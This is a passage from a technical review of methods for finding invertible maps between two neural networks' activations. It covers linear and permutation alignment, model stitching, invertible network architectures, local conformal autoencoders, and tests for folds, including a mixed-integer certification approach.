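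The map from coordinates back to activations can also hide a poor alignment. Stroescu fitted the final interpolator from the aligned coordinates of network 1, $O\varphi(y)$, to the activations of network 2, using every sampled pair. The interpolator therefore corrects for any misfit left by $O$. Without smoothing, it passes through all the samples, so its error there is close to zero however badly the coordinates match. It also needs every sample to be paired, as a direct regression between activations would. Fitting $\psi^{-1}$ from network 2's own coordinates exposes any misalignment, because the error then carries through to the reconstructed activations.

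## Linear, stitched and invertible-by-design alternatives

If we can run both networks on the same inputs, each input gives a matched pair of activations. It is then often better to regress one network's activations on the other's than to use neighbourhoods and diffusion maps. Regression needs only a matched pair near every point where the map has to work. The method of Bertalan and colleagues can work with a handful of matched pairs, but it also needs a neighbourhood around every point, so it is worth using mainly when pairs are scarce, for example when two groups have measured the same system at different times with different instruments.

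Regression guarantees the smallest average error on the pairs, but only within a family of maps chosen in advance. In the earlier example, neurons A and B compute $2x$ and $x + x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 1. The best straight-line map from A's activation $u$ to B's is $u - 1/6$, which is invertible everywhere but wrong by about 0.17 at both ends of the interval. Adding a squared term gives the exact map, $u/2 + u^2/4$. This map is invertible on the data, where $u$ runs from 0 to 2, but not over all $u$, because it folds at $u = -1$. The neighbourhood method doesn't require us to guess the form of the map, though errors in its distances and interpolation carry through to the result.

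A family with too little freedom can't fit the true map, and one with too much may fit a map that has no inverse.

### Permutations

The strictest family of maps pairs each neuron in one network with exactly one neuron in the other. To fit such a map, we run both networks on the same inputs, compute the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other, and choose the pairing with the largest total correlation. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant doesn't change the pairing. Because the pairing is one-to-one, we can always invert the map by reversing each pair.

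*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) paired neurons across four image classifiers that had the same architecture but different starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. The first pairing rule matched each neuron with its most highly correlated neuron in another network, even if that neuron already had a match. The second used each neuron only once and chose the pairing with the highest total correlation. Only the second guarantees an invertible map. Suppose neuron 1 has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with neurons A and B in the other network, and neuron 2 has correlations of 0.85 and 0.3. The first rule matches both neurons with A, so nothing maps to B. The second matches neuron 1 with B and neuron 2 with A, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.2.

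In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, even when neurons could share a partner. Where requiring one-to-one pairs changed a neuron's partner, the correlation was often much lower. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to describe faces where the other uses five, so one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. The fit was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, kept seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the poor matches.

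### Which linear maps commute with the activation function

There is a good reason to try permutations before anything else. Godfrey and colleagues asked which invertible matrices $A$ can pass through an activation function $\sigma$, in the sense that some other invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If such a $B$ exists, the next layer's weights can cancel the change with $B^{-1}$, as they do when neurons are rescaled.

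For ReLU, three choices of $x$ are enough to find every such $A$. Let $e_j$ be the input with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere.

1. With $x = e_j$, the equation says that column $j$ of $B$ is column $j$ of $A$ with any negative entries replaced by zero.
2. With $x = -e_j$, the right-hand side is zero, so column $j$ of $A$ has no negative entries. It follows that $B = A$.
3. With $x = e_j - t e_k$ for $t > 0$ and $k \ne j$, row $i$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_{ij} - t a_{ik}) = a_{ij}$. If $a_{ij}$ is positive, $a_{ik}$ must be zero.

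Each row of $A$ therefore has only one nonzero entry, which is positive. Since $A$ is invertible, each column has exactly one too, so $A$ just reorders the neurons and rescales them by positive factors.

Which matrices work depends on the activation function. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, allows the same matrices as ReLU. The sigmoid and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, allow only reordering. A power $x^d$ allows reordering and any nonzero rescaling, with the scale factors raised to the power $d$ in $B$. With no activation function, every invertible matrix works.

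Godfrey and colleagues checked the ReLU result on a five-layer classifier of small colour photographs. They multiplied one layer's weights by a random matrix, froze the layers up to that point, and retrained the later ones. The classifier lost much less accuracy when the matrix reordered and rescaled the neurons than when it was a random orthogonal matrix, which the later layers could not cancel.

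### Orthogonal maps

We can fit an orthogonal map to raw activations with the same Procrustes method that aligned the diffusion-map coordinates. The map never amplifies errors in either direction. It requires activation vectors of equal length, so if we recorded fewer neurons from one network, we can pad its vectors with zeros.

An orthogonal map preserves all distances, so it fits only if both networks stretch the input manifold in the same way, up to one overall scale factor if rescaling is allowed. This is why Bertalan and colleagues correct the stretching first. An orthogonal map can also produce negative values, which ReLU neurons never output. For example, a 45-degree rotation can send the activations (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). Every orthogonal matrix other than a permutation produces negative values from some non-negative activations, though possibly not from any that real inputs produce.

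Orthogonal maps match separately trained networks somewhat better than maps that only reorder and positively rescale activations, but neither kind comes close to a perfect match. Godfrey and colleagues compared 32 pairs of separately trained classifiers on a similarity score from 0 to 1. At one early layer, the average score was 0.62 with only reordering and positive rescaling, and 0.77 with orthogonal maps. At a later layer, the averages were 0.44 and 0.51.

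### General linear and affine maps

An unrestricted linear map can also stretch and mix. Put network 1's activations in a matrix $X$, with one input per row, and network 2's in a matrix $Y$. The least-squares map is

$$M = X^\dagger Y,$$

where $X^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$. An affine map also adds a constant. Between two layers of 512 neurons, $M$ has 262,144 entries, so it takes at least 512 pairs to determine them.

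$M$ has an inverse on the whole space if it is square and has full rank. The fit doesn't guarantee this, and the inverse is of little use if $M$ is nearly singular. If $M$ shrinks one direction by a factor of 1,000, its inverse multiplies errors in that direction by 1,000. Fitting a second regression for the reverse map avoids this amplification, but the two maps don't undo each other. For two neurons with correlation $r$ and equal variance, the regression slope is $r$ both ways, so a round trip multiplies deviations from the mean by $r^2$. With $r = 0.9$, each deviation shrinks by about a fifth.

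Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested linear maps by stitching, which uses the map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. For each of three kinds of image classifier, they joined pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights. The least-squares map kept accuracy fairly high at many layers but ruined it at several others. Orthogonal maps did as well as least squares in the later layers. When they instead trained the map to make the stitched network perform well, even the worst case, just after the first layer of a ResNet-20, kept 80% of the receiving network's accuracy.

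### Matching activations or lowering the task loss

*Direct matching* fits $M$ by minimising the distance between its output and network 2's own activations. *Task-loss matching* runs network 2's later layers on $M$'s output and fits $M$ to minimise the error in the final output, while keeping both networks' weights fixed.

Task-loss matching ignores anything the later layers don't use. Suppose network 2's output is $h_1 + h_2$. A map that replaces $(h_1, h_2)$ with $(h_1 + h_2, 0)$ leaves every output unchanged, so it does not raise the task loss, but it collapses a plane to a line and has no inverse. Direct matching, by contrast, penalises errors that don't affect the output. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) points out that ReLU removes differences between negative numbers. If the map acts just before a ReLU, predicting −3 instead of −1 adds 4 to the squared error but has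 no effect on the later layers.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, show that task-loss matching can fail to identify corresponding layers. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers, then looked for the best match for each layer. Within one network, every layer should match itself best. With direct matching, every layer did, but with task-loss matching only 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers did. Between separately trained ResNets, the error left by direct matching identified the corresponding layer in 92.5% of cases, against 35% for task-loss matching. Both methods did badly on transformers, at 25% and 10%. The task-loss maps had started from the direct ones, so the further training made them worse at identifying layers. Balogh and Jelasity argue that this training produces activations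 that lead to the right answers but are unlike any the receiving network normally has.

The comparison gives different results for large models trained on different data. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, trained on images and text. Both models have 24 layers. The researchers added a compromise, *final-feature matching*, which compares the stitched network's last-layer activations with those of the receiving network and needs no labels. The table gives accuracy on a satellite-image task with the two models joined after layer 2.

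| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 46.7% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 53.5% |
| Stitched, task-loss matching | 25.1% |
| Stitched, direct matching | 49.4% |
| Stitched, final-feature matching | 51.4% |

Task-loss matching fails here because the training signal must pass back through 22 fixed layers. It does much better near the end of the network, reaching 68.6% after layer 22. Direct matching leaves a tiny error at the join, but the later layers amplify it. Final-feature matching in effect weights each error by how much it changes the final features.

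Direct matching is the better starting point for an invertible map between activations, because the map has to reproduce every direction, including those the later layers don't use. Training on the task loss afterwards may raise accuracy, but then we have to check again that the map has an inverse. Different maps can also reach good accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching matrices from different random starting points and kept those that preserved at least 80% of the accuracy. In most layers of a ten-layer network, averaging two of these matrices gave another good one, but in the first three layers it didn't.

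### Model Alignment Search

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) requires an invertible map for the part of the activations that matters to a task, and judges the map by its effects on behaviour in both networks. The method extends distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which looks inside a single network for directions that behave like a variable in a computer program.

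Each network gets its own invertible matrix, $Q_1$ or $Q_2$, which converts its activations into new coordinates. The first $k$ coordinates should hold the same information in both networks, and the rest hold whatever is left. To test this, we copy the shared coordinates from network 1 into network 2:

$$h_2^{\text{new}} = Q_2^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_2 h_2 + D\,Q_1 h_1\big).$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the shared coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and the two networks have the same width. (If the widths differ, Grant pads or trims $D$.) We then run the rest of network 2 from $h_2^{\text{new}}$.

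Grant's main task is counting. A network reads a series of object tokens and then a trigger token, and must output one response token per object. Suppose network 1 has seen three objects and network 2 has seen five. If the shared coordinates hold the count, network 2 should give three responses after the swap, once the trigger arrives.

Training adjusts $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ until swaps have the predicted effect, and leaves the networks unchanged. It includes swaps in both directions and swaps between two runs of the same network, which help separate the relevant coordinates from the irrelevant ones. The score is the share of new swaps after which the network behaves exactly as predicted. Grant reports the score for the worse direction, so a map that works only one way scores badly.

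The conference abstract of *Model Alignment Search* describes the matrices as invertible linear transformations, but the experiments use orthogonal matrices with a scale factor. The related *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible matrix for the single-network method. The orthogonal version has an exact and stable inverse, but it does not correct uneven stretching.

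For pairs of small recurrent networks that differed only in their starting weights, swaps worked well with as few as four shared coordinates out of 128, and one-way stitching was nearly perfect with a rank-two matrix. A stitching matrix can draw on activity in network 1 that has no effect on network 1's own behaviour, and it needs to produce only one workable activation for each behaviour of network 2, so the smaller number doesn't mean that stitching found a better match.

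Grant compared a recurrent network with a transformer trained on the same counting task. Swaps between their hidden states mostly failed, although two standard measures of similarity were fairly high. The recurrent network carries a running count, whereas the transformer recomputes the count at each step, so overwriting one of the transformer's hidden states doesn't have the same effect. Networks that had to round the count or give it modulo 4 also had usable internal counts, but these transferred less well between tasks.

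Grant also tried the method on copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, some fine-tuned on toxic text and some on non-toxic text. Swaps worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. The non-toxic models showed no significant difference, so the results are weak evidence that the method could detect toxicity.

For $n$ networks, Model Alignment Search needs $n$ matrices, while stitching every pair in both directions needs $n(n-1)$. The neighbourhood method has the same advantage because it also maps each network separately to common coordinates. But Model Alignment Search translates only the shared coordinates, and Grant does not guarantee that these exclude all irrelevant activity. A good score shows that two networks can exchange the information a task needs, but it doesn't provide a map between all their activations.

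### Inter-animal transforms

Neuroscientists comparing two brains face a similar problem, because the neurons have no natural pairing. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) proposes using the strictest family of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A good network model of the brain should then be indistinguishable from another animal under the same family of maps.

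They first looked for this family in image networks that differed only in starting weights and the order of the training data. The networks' activation function was softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU. Linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's only moderately well, but it did much better on the weighted sums that go into softplus. They therefore built a map that undoes softplus, applies a linear map and reapplies softplus.

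A single softplus neuron shows why it helps to undo the activation function before applying a linear map. Suppose the weighted sum in network 2 is always twice the one in network 1. A sum of 1 in network 1 gives activations of 1.31 and 2.13 in the two networks, and a sum of −1 gives 0.31 and 0.13. No single scale factor maps the activations of network 1 to those of network 2, because the first has to grow by 62% and the second has to shrink by 60%. Undoing softplus with $z = \ln(e^y - 1)$ recovers the sums exactly. The full map undoes softplus, applies a linear map and reapplies softplus, so it has an inverse whenever the linear map does. ReLU can't be undone this way, because it sends every negative sum to zero.

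Thobani and colleagues found that this map predicted activations nearly as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, and was better at telling layers apart. One-to-one matching was worse at both. An approximate version of the map also beat linear regression in recordings from 31 mice, but not in human brain scans, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect of individual neurons' activation functions.

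The paper also calls for mapping in both directions. Several networks predicted human brain responses about equally well with linear regression, but predicting the networks' activations from the brain separated them clearly. A network with many spurious features can still predict the brain if it also contains the right features, but the brain can't predict the spurious ones. The paper says the maps may have no inverse, so mapping in both directions can reveal when one side has extra information, but it doesn't give a single invertible map. Recording only some of a brain's neurons could also lower the brain-to-network score for reasons unrelated to the network.

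### Networks that are invertible by design

Some neural network architectures are invertible for any choice of weights. We can train one by ordinary regression to predict $H_2(x)$ from $H_1(x)$, without having to guess the form of the map.

The usual building block is a *coupling layer*. Split the activations into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. An additive coupling layer computes

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + t(x_1),$$

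where $t$ can be any neural network. To invert it, copy $x_1$ back from $y_1$, compute $t(x_1)$ again and subtract it:

$$x_1 = y_1, \qquad x_2 = y_2 - t(y_1).$$

For example, let $t(x_1) = x_1^2$. The activations (0.5, 0.2) become (0.5, 0.45), and subtracting $0.5^2$ from 0.45 gives back 0.2. We can invert the layer even though $t$ gives $x_1$ and $-x_1$ the same value, because $x_1$ passes through unchanged. One layer alters only half of the activations, so we stack several and swap the roles of the two parts from one layer to the next. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses stacks of this kind as alignment maps and finds them flexible enough to fit even networks that don't solve the task.

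An affine coupling layer also multiplies $x_2$ by a scale factor that depends on $x_1$ and is never zero. The inverse subtracts the shift and then divides by the scale factor. The scaling makes uneven stretching easier to represent, since an additive layer always preserves volume.

*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) takes another approach, which changes all the activations at once. Each layer computes

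$$y = x + g(x),$$

where $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a factor $L$. If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ gave the same $y$, then $x - x'$ would equal $g(x') - g(x)$, which is shorter than $x - x'$ unless both are zero. So no two inputs merge. The limit of 1 matters, because $g(x) = -x$ has a constant of exactly 1 and sends everything to zero.

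The inverse has no formula, but we can compute it by repetition. Start from $x^{(0)} = y$ and apply

$$x^{(k+1)} = y - g\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

With $g(x) = 0.5 \sin x$ and $y = 1$, this gives 1, 0.579, 0.726, 0.668, 0.690 and so on, settling at 0.684. Each step multiplies the error by at most $L$. Twenty steps reduce the error by a factor of about a million if $L = 0.5$, but perhaps by a factor of only eight if $L = 0.9$. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 steps were enough in most cases, though the experiments usually ran 50 to 100.

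The condition on $g$ also limits each layer to stretching distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, which is less than 2, so strong stretching takes many layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a related loss of expressiveness in networks that never stretch distances. A residual layer cannot produce a mirror image either. With one recorded neuron per network, the map is always increasing, so if one neuron's activation rises where the other's falls, we have to flip the sign of one of them first.

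Every map that is invertible on the whole space has a subtler limit. Suppose the inputs form a closed loop and we record three neurons in each network. The activations could form a plain ring in one network and a knot in the other. A smooth invertible map between the two curves exists, but none extends to all of three-dimensional space, because it would have to untie the knot, which is impossible in three dimensions. Recording a fourth neuron removes this limit, because any knot can be untied in four dimensions. In general, $2d + 2$ neurons are enough, one more than the embedding theorem requires.

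### Exploding inverses

A map with an exact mathematical inverse can still be impossible to invert accurately on a computer. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* with affine coupling layers that multiply part of the input, $x_2$, by 0.1 and add 0.123456789. After eight layers, the original $x_2$ contributes only a hundred-millionth of its value to the result, which is about the size of the rounding errors in single precision. The inverse multiplies by 10 eight times, making those errors about as large as $x_2$ itself.

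An additive layer provably has a fixed limit on how much its inverse can stretch distances, as long as $t$ has a finite Lipschitz constant. An affine layer has such a limit only within a bounded region. For a residual layer, the limit is $1/(1 - L)$, or 10 if $L = 0.9$. These limits multiply across layers, so a deep residual network can still have a poor inverse if $L$ is close to 1.

The failures mostly appear away from the training data. Behrmann and colleagues ran images forward and then backward through two models trained on the same set of small photographs. One was Glow, which uses affine coupling layers, and the other was a residual flow, which uses invertible residual layers.

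| Images | Glow: infinite error | Glow: mean error otherwise | Residual flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 25% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |

Glow reconstructed familiar images far more accurately than the residual flow but failed completely on noise, while the residual flow's error was never infinite. There was no sign of this failure during training. We should therefore test a map between two networks by making round trips with activations from inputs that were not used to fit it. If these fail, one remedy is to keep the scale factors between 0.5 and 1, so that each layer's inverse at most doubles rounding errors in $x_2$. Another is to penalise strong stretching in both directions during training, though this protects only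 the region the training points cover.

### Local conformal autoencoders

The methods so far need matched pairs or a task to train on. *LOCA* (Peterfreund, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2020) introduced the local conformal autoencoder, which uses neighbourhoods instead and replaces the diffusion map with a trained network. The paper shares three authors with the 2020 preprint on transformations between networks.

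It has two parts. The encoder $\rho$ turns activations into coordinates, and the decoder $\gamma$ turns coordinates back into activations. Let $Y_i$ be the activations in neighbourhood $i$, whose inputs have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and let $C(\rho(Y_i))$ be the covariance of their coordinates. Training alternates between reducing a whitening loss and a reconstruction loss:

$$L_{\text{white}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big\| \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\, C(\rho(Y_i)) - I \Big\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{recon}} = \text{average of } \|y - \gamma(\rho(y))\|^2.$$

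The whitening loss is zero if every neighbourhood becomes a round cloud of the same size. The combined map from inputs to coordinates then stretches nothing, so it preserves distances along the manifold. With this loss alone, the encoder could still lay two distant parts of the manifold on top of each other. The reconstruction loss prevents this, because the decoder couldn't reconstruct both parts from the same coordinates.

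We train one autoencoder for each network. If both succeed and the neighbourhoods are consistent, the two sets of coordinates differ only by a rotation or reflection $O$ and a shift $c$. A few matched pairs determine these, and the map is

$$T(y) = \gamma_2\big(O\rho_1(y) + c\big).$$

Mapping new activations requires no neighbourhood or separate interpolation, and there is no large similarity matrix to factorise. However, the inverse is only as accurate as the reconstruction, because the architecture does not force $\gamma$ to undo $\rho$ exactly.

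The coordinates also change more evenly with position than those of a diffusion map. On a line segment, the first diffusion-map coordinate follows a cosine, which is nearly flat at the ends. Moving a tenth of the segment's length changes this coordinate more than six times as much in the middle as at an end, so small errors in the coordinate cause larger errors in position near the ends.

Peterfreund and colleagues compared an autoencoder with two versions of diffusion maps on Singer and Coifman's example of a square distorted into a mushroom shape. They measured how far distances between coordinates differed from the true distances. The error was 0.000015 for the autoencoder, 0.002 for diffusion maps with the Mahalanobis correction and 0.03 for ordinary diffusion maps. This measure favours the autoencoder, which aims to preserve distances, whereas matching two networks only requires their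 coordinates to agree with each other. The more relevant result may be that an autoencoder trained only on a frame around the edge of the square gave errors of about 0.0001 both inside the frame and slightly beyond it. Diffusion maps have no natural way to cover such gaps.

The table compares these options with the neighbourhood method.

| Map family | Data needed | Invertible by construction? | Main risk |
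|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Matched pairs | Yes, if no two neurons share a partner | Many neurons have no close counterpart |
| Orthogonal | Matched pairs | Yes | Can't correct uneven stretching |
| Linear or affine, direct matching | Many matched pairs | No; needs full rank | Poor fit to curved relationships; unstable inverse |
| Linear or affine, task-loss matching | Inputs with labels or target outputs | No | Good accuracy from unnatural activations |
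| Model Alignment Search | Swaps with predictable effects on behaviour | Yes, for the shared coordinates | Leaves other activity untranslated |
| Inter-animal three-step map | Matched pairs; known activation function | Only if the activation function and linear part are invertible | Doesn't work exactly with ReLU |
| Coupling network | Many matched pairs | Yes | Exploding inverse, especially with affine layers |
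| Invertible residual network | Many matched pairs | Yes, if $L < 1$ in every layer | Needs many layers for strong stretching |
| Local conformal autoencoder | Consistent neighbourhoods; a few pairs | No; relies on reconstruction | Imperfect training leaves the coordinates mismatched |
| Diffusion maps with Mahalanobis distance | Consistent neighbourhoods; a few pairs | Yes on the samples, if the coordinates separate them | Errors in distances and interpolation |

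## Testing the map beyond the training points

A map that fits the map-fitting set well may still fail on other inputs in three ways. It may interpolate badly between the inputs in that set. It may extrapolate badly outside the set's range. Or an invertible map may not exist, because far from the networks' training data, one network gives two inputs the same activations while the other gives them different ones.

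Neurons A and B from earlier, which compute $2x$ and $x + x^2$, show the difference. Suppose we record both at $x = 0, 0.1, \ldots, 1$ and join the matched pairs with straight lines. Between the recorded inputs, this map is wrong by at most 0.0025. If we extend the last line to $x = 1.5$, it gives 3.45 instead of 3.75, an error 120 times as large. An invertible map still exists in this wider range, and we can find it by recording more inputs up to 1.5. More inputs wouldn't help for the outputs in the parabola experiment.

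When a map fails on new inputs, adding some of them to the map-fitting set and refitting can help show why. If the error on the other new inputs disappears, the old map had only extrapolated badly. If the error remains, either the family of maps is too rigid or no suitable map exists.

### The parabola again

Stroescu repeated the parabola experiment with the same two architectures, again training both networks on 10,240 inputs between $-1$ and 0. The map joined the single hidden neuron of network 1 to the eight neurons in the last hidden layer of network 2. Stroescu fitted the map on 512 evenly spaced inputs covering $[-1, 1]$, each with a neighbourhood of 1,024 points.

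To test the map, Stroescu took 1,024 evenly spaced inputs on the same interval and shifted them all by 0.00005. For each input, the program ran one network up to its hidden layer, mapped the activations to the other network, and applied that network's output layer. The mean squared difference from the receiving network's own output was $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ when mapping to network 2 and $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ when mapping to network 1. The typical errors were therefore about 0.00015 and 0.0004, on a task whose values range from $-1$ to 0.

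This tests interpolation. Half of the test inputs lie outside the networks' training set, but the inputs used to fit the map cover that half as densely as the other. The low errors on that half are good evidence that the two networks' hidden activations correspond on inputs where both networks are inaccurate. To test extrapolation, one could fit the map on inputs up to 0.5 and test it between 0.5 and 1.

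The test is easier than it looks, even as a test of interpolation. The fitting inputs are 1/256 apart. If the test inputs follow the same spacing rule, half of them lie only 0.00005 from a fitting input, where the interpolator is almost exact. Nearly all the error then comes from the other half, which lie close to the midpoints between fitting inputs, so the mean squared error on that half is about twice the reported figure.

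The thesis states that the validation inputs for the two networks also came from $[-1, 0]$, but the validation losses were 0.110 and 0.057, about 4,000 and 69,000 times the training losses. As in the original experiment, losses this large suggest that the validation set covered the whole interval. This matters slightly because training stopped once the validation loss had not improved for ten epochs (passes through the training data), so the right half would have influenced when training stopped, even though it never contributed directly to a weight update.

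### Held-out error and round trips

The simplest test is to compare mapped and true activations on held-out inputs, in both directions. Dividing each error by the variance of the true activation also helps, because an error of 0.01 is serious for a neuron that varies by only 0.02.

A fold that causes an error of 0.3 on 1% of the inputs adds only 0.0009 to the mean squared error, so it can be hard to detect from the mean. The largest errors, and the inputs where they occur, are more useful for finding folds. A fold can still go undetected if it lies between the test inputs or outside their range.

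A round trip maps activations to the other network and back, and compares the result with the starting point. Let $T_{12}$ and $T_{21}$ be maps fitted separately in the two directions, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the activations of the two networks on the same input. If $T_{21}$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, then

$$\|T_{21}(T_{12}(y_1)) - y_1\| \le L\,\|T_{12}(y_1) - y_2\| + \|T_{21}(y_2) - y_1\|.$$

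When the held-out errors are small in both directions, the round-trip error can be large only if the return map $T_{21}$ is steep, as it is near a fold.

The round-trip test needs no matched pairs, so we can use it on inputs that only one of the networks can process. But it can't detect a wrong pairing, such as the earlier map that pairs each input $x$ with $1 - x$. Even a map with random weights passes the test if it is invertible by design, because it returns every activation to its starting point.

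Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, faced this problem when they trained translators between text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They had no matched pairs to train on, so they penalised round-trip errors instead. They also trained other networks to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and penalised translations that changed how similar the embeddings of different texts were to each other. These extra terms rule out many invertible but wrong translations, but they still had to test the learned translation on matched pairs to find out whether it was right.

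### Stitching the mapped activations into the second network

Stitching shows how much the map's errors affect the receiving network's output. We should compare the stitched output with that network's own output on the same input, rather than with the correct answer, because a perfect map has to reproduce the receiving network's mistakes on the right half of the parabola.

The main weakness of this test, as with task-loss matching, is that some errors in the mapped activations may not affect the output of the later layers. In Stroescu's experiment, the output of network 1 is its one hidden activation, rescaled and shifted, so any error in that activation shows up in the stitched output. The output of network 2 is a weighted sum of eight activations, so errors in seven of eight independent directions leave it unchanged. The thesis reports errors in the activations themselves only at the inputs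 used to fit the map, where those errors are bound to be close to zero.

The stitched output also doesn't show any misalignment that the final interpolator corrects. On the test inputs, the mean squared error between the aligned diffusion-map coordinates was still about 0.00024. If the eigenvectors had unit length, their mean square over 512 inputs was about 0.002, so the error was around 12% of that.

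A failed stitching test needs a control. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted linear maps between two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, at several depths. With maps between the last layers, the stitched models answered 70% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly in one direction and 58% in the other. With maps between layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, they answered none correctly. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers.

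However, the paper describes passing the mapped activations to the receiving model's output head, the final step that turns activations into predicted words. If this skipped the layers in between, the receiving model's own middle-layer activations might also have scored 0%. Decoding them the same way would show whether they do. The paper also reports a residual of about $10^{-12}$ at every depth, but a linear map with about 4,000 inputs can't normally fit 1.55 million pairs that closely. The residual probably measures how accurately the computer solved the equations, rather than how well the map fits the data.

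### Searching for folds

Derivatives can reveal a fold without a pair of test inputs that happen to collide. By the chain rule, a smooth map with $T(N_1(x)) = N_2(x)$ satisfies $J_2 = J_T J_1$, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the Jacobians of the two networks. If each network has as many outputs as the inputs have dimensions, then

$$\det J_T = \frac{\det J_2}{\det J_1}.$$

$T$ becomes flat where only the numerator is zero and infinitely steep where only the denominator is zero. If we record more neurons than there are dimensions, we can instead apply the earlier rank test to each network.

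For the two formulas that stood in for the parabola networks, the ratio is one slope divided by the other. The slope of the map from network 1's output to network 2's is 1.03 at $x = -0.5$, 0.76 at $-0.1$, zero at 0, $-1.6$ at 0.1 and $-39$ at 0.5. The change of sign marks the fold. A map does exist in this direction, but it amplifies errors near $x = 0.5$, where an error of 0.001 in network 1's output becomes an error of about 0.04 after mapping.

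Bertalan and colleagues propose using this kind of search to study generalisation. One starts from the training set, moves outwards through the input space and records where the map first becomes singular.

ReLU networks have constant slopes on each linear piece, so the determinant can jump from positive to negative without being zero. For these networks, Cui and colleagues look for neighbouring pieces whose determinants have opposite signs. They also point out that a zero derivative doesn't prove a fold, since $x^3$ has slope zero at $x = 0$ and is still invertible.

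Like the rank test, checking derivatives can miss merged inputs that are far apart. Suppose a network doubles the angle of each point on a flat ring, so that a point at 30° moves to 60°. This stretches the ring without flattening it anywhere, but it sends opposite points to the same place. A search over a grid of sample points can also miss a narrow fold between them.

### Certifying a whole region

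All of these tests check a finite number of inputs. Cui and colleagues check every pair of inputs in a region by solving an optimisation problem. Let $B$ be a closed and bounded region, and define

$$p_{12} = \max \|N_2(x) - N_2(x')\| \quad \text{subject to } x, x' \in B \text{ and } N_1(x) = N_1(x').$$

The constraint allows only pairs that network 1 merges. Setting $x = x'$ always satisfies it and gives zero, so the maximum can't be negative. $N_2$ is a function of $N_1$ on $B$ exactly when the maximum is zero, by the merging criterion. Swapping the networks gives $p_{21}$, and an invertible map exists on $B$ exactly when both maxima are zero.

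With the parabola formulas, network 1 merges no inputs, so $p_{12} = 0$ on all of $[-1, 1]$. Network 2 merges $x$ with $-x$. Network 1's outputs differ most for the pair 1 and $-1$, where they are 0.05 and $-0.99$, so $p_{21} = 1.04$. The solver also returns the pair of inputs that gives the maximum, and we can check this pair by running both networks on it.

The difficulty is to solve the problem exactly, since a method that finds only a local maximum might stop at zero and miss a fold. ReLU networks make this possible because each neuron is either on or off. Let $z$ be a neuron's weighted sum, with known bounds $l \le z \le u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, and let $h = \max(0, z)$ be its activation. Add a variable $t$ that can only be 0 or 1, and require

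$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - t), \qquad h \le ut.$$

If $t = 1$, the third condition becomes $h \le z$, which together with $h \ge z$ gives $h = z$. If $t = 0$, the last condition becomes $h \le 0$, which together with $h \ge 0$ gives $h = 0$. The constraints rule out the wrong value of $t$. For example, if $z = -1$, then $t = 1$ would require $h$ to be both at most $-1$ and at least 0.

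Everything else in the network is linear. If $B$ is a box and we measure the difference between outputs by its largest coordinate, the problem becomes a *mixed-integer linear program*, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Every neuron in both networks appears twice, once for each of the two inputs. A few extra 0-or-1 variables select the output coordinate with the largest difference.

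Solvers for such programs use branch and bound. They fix some of the switches, let the others take any value between 0 and 1, and solve this easier, relaxed problem. If its best solution is no better than the best found so far for the original problem, they discard every combination that contains those fixed switches. Tight bounds $l$ and $u$ let them discard more combinations. Cui and colleagues compute the bounds with interval arithmetic. For example, if both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, the sum $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ must lie between $-2.5$ and 3.5.

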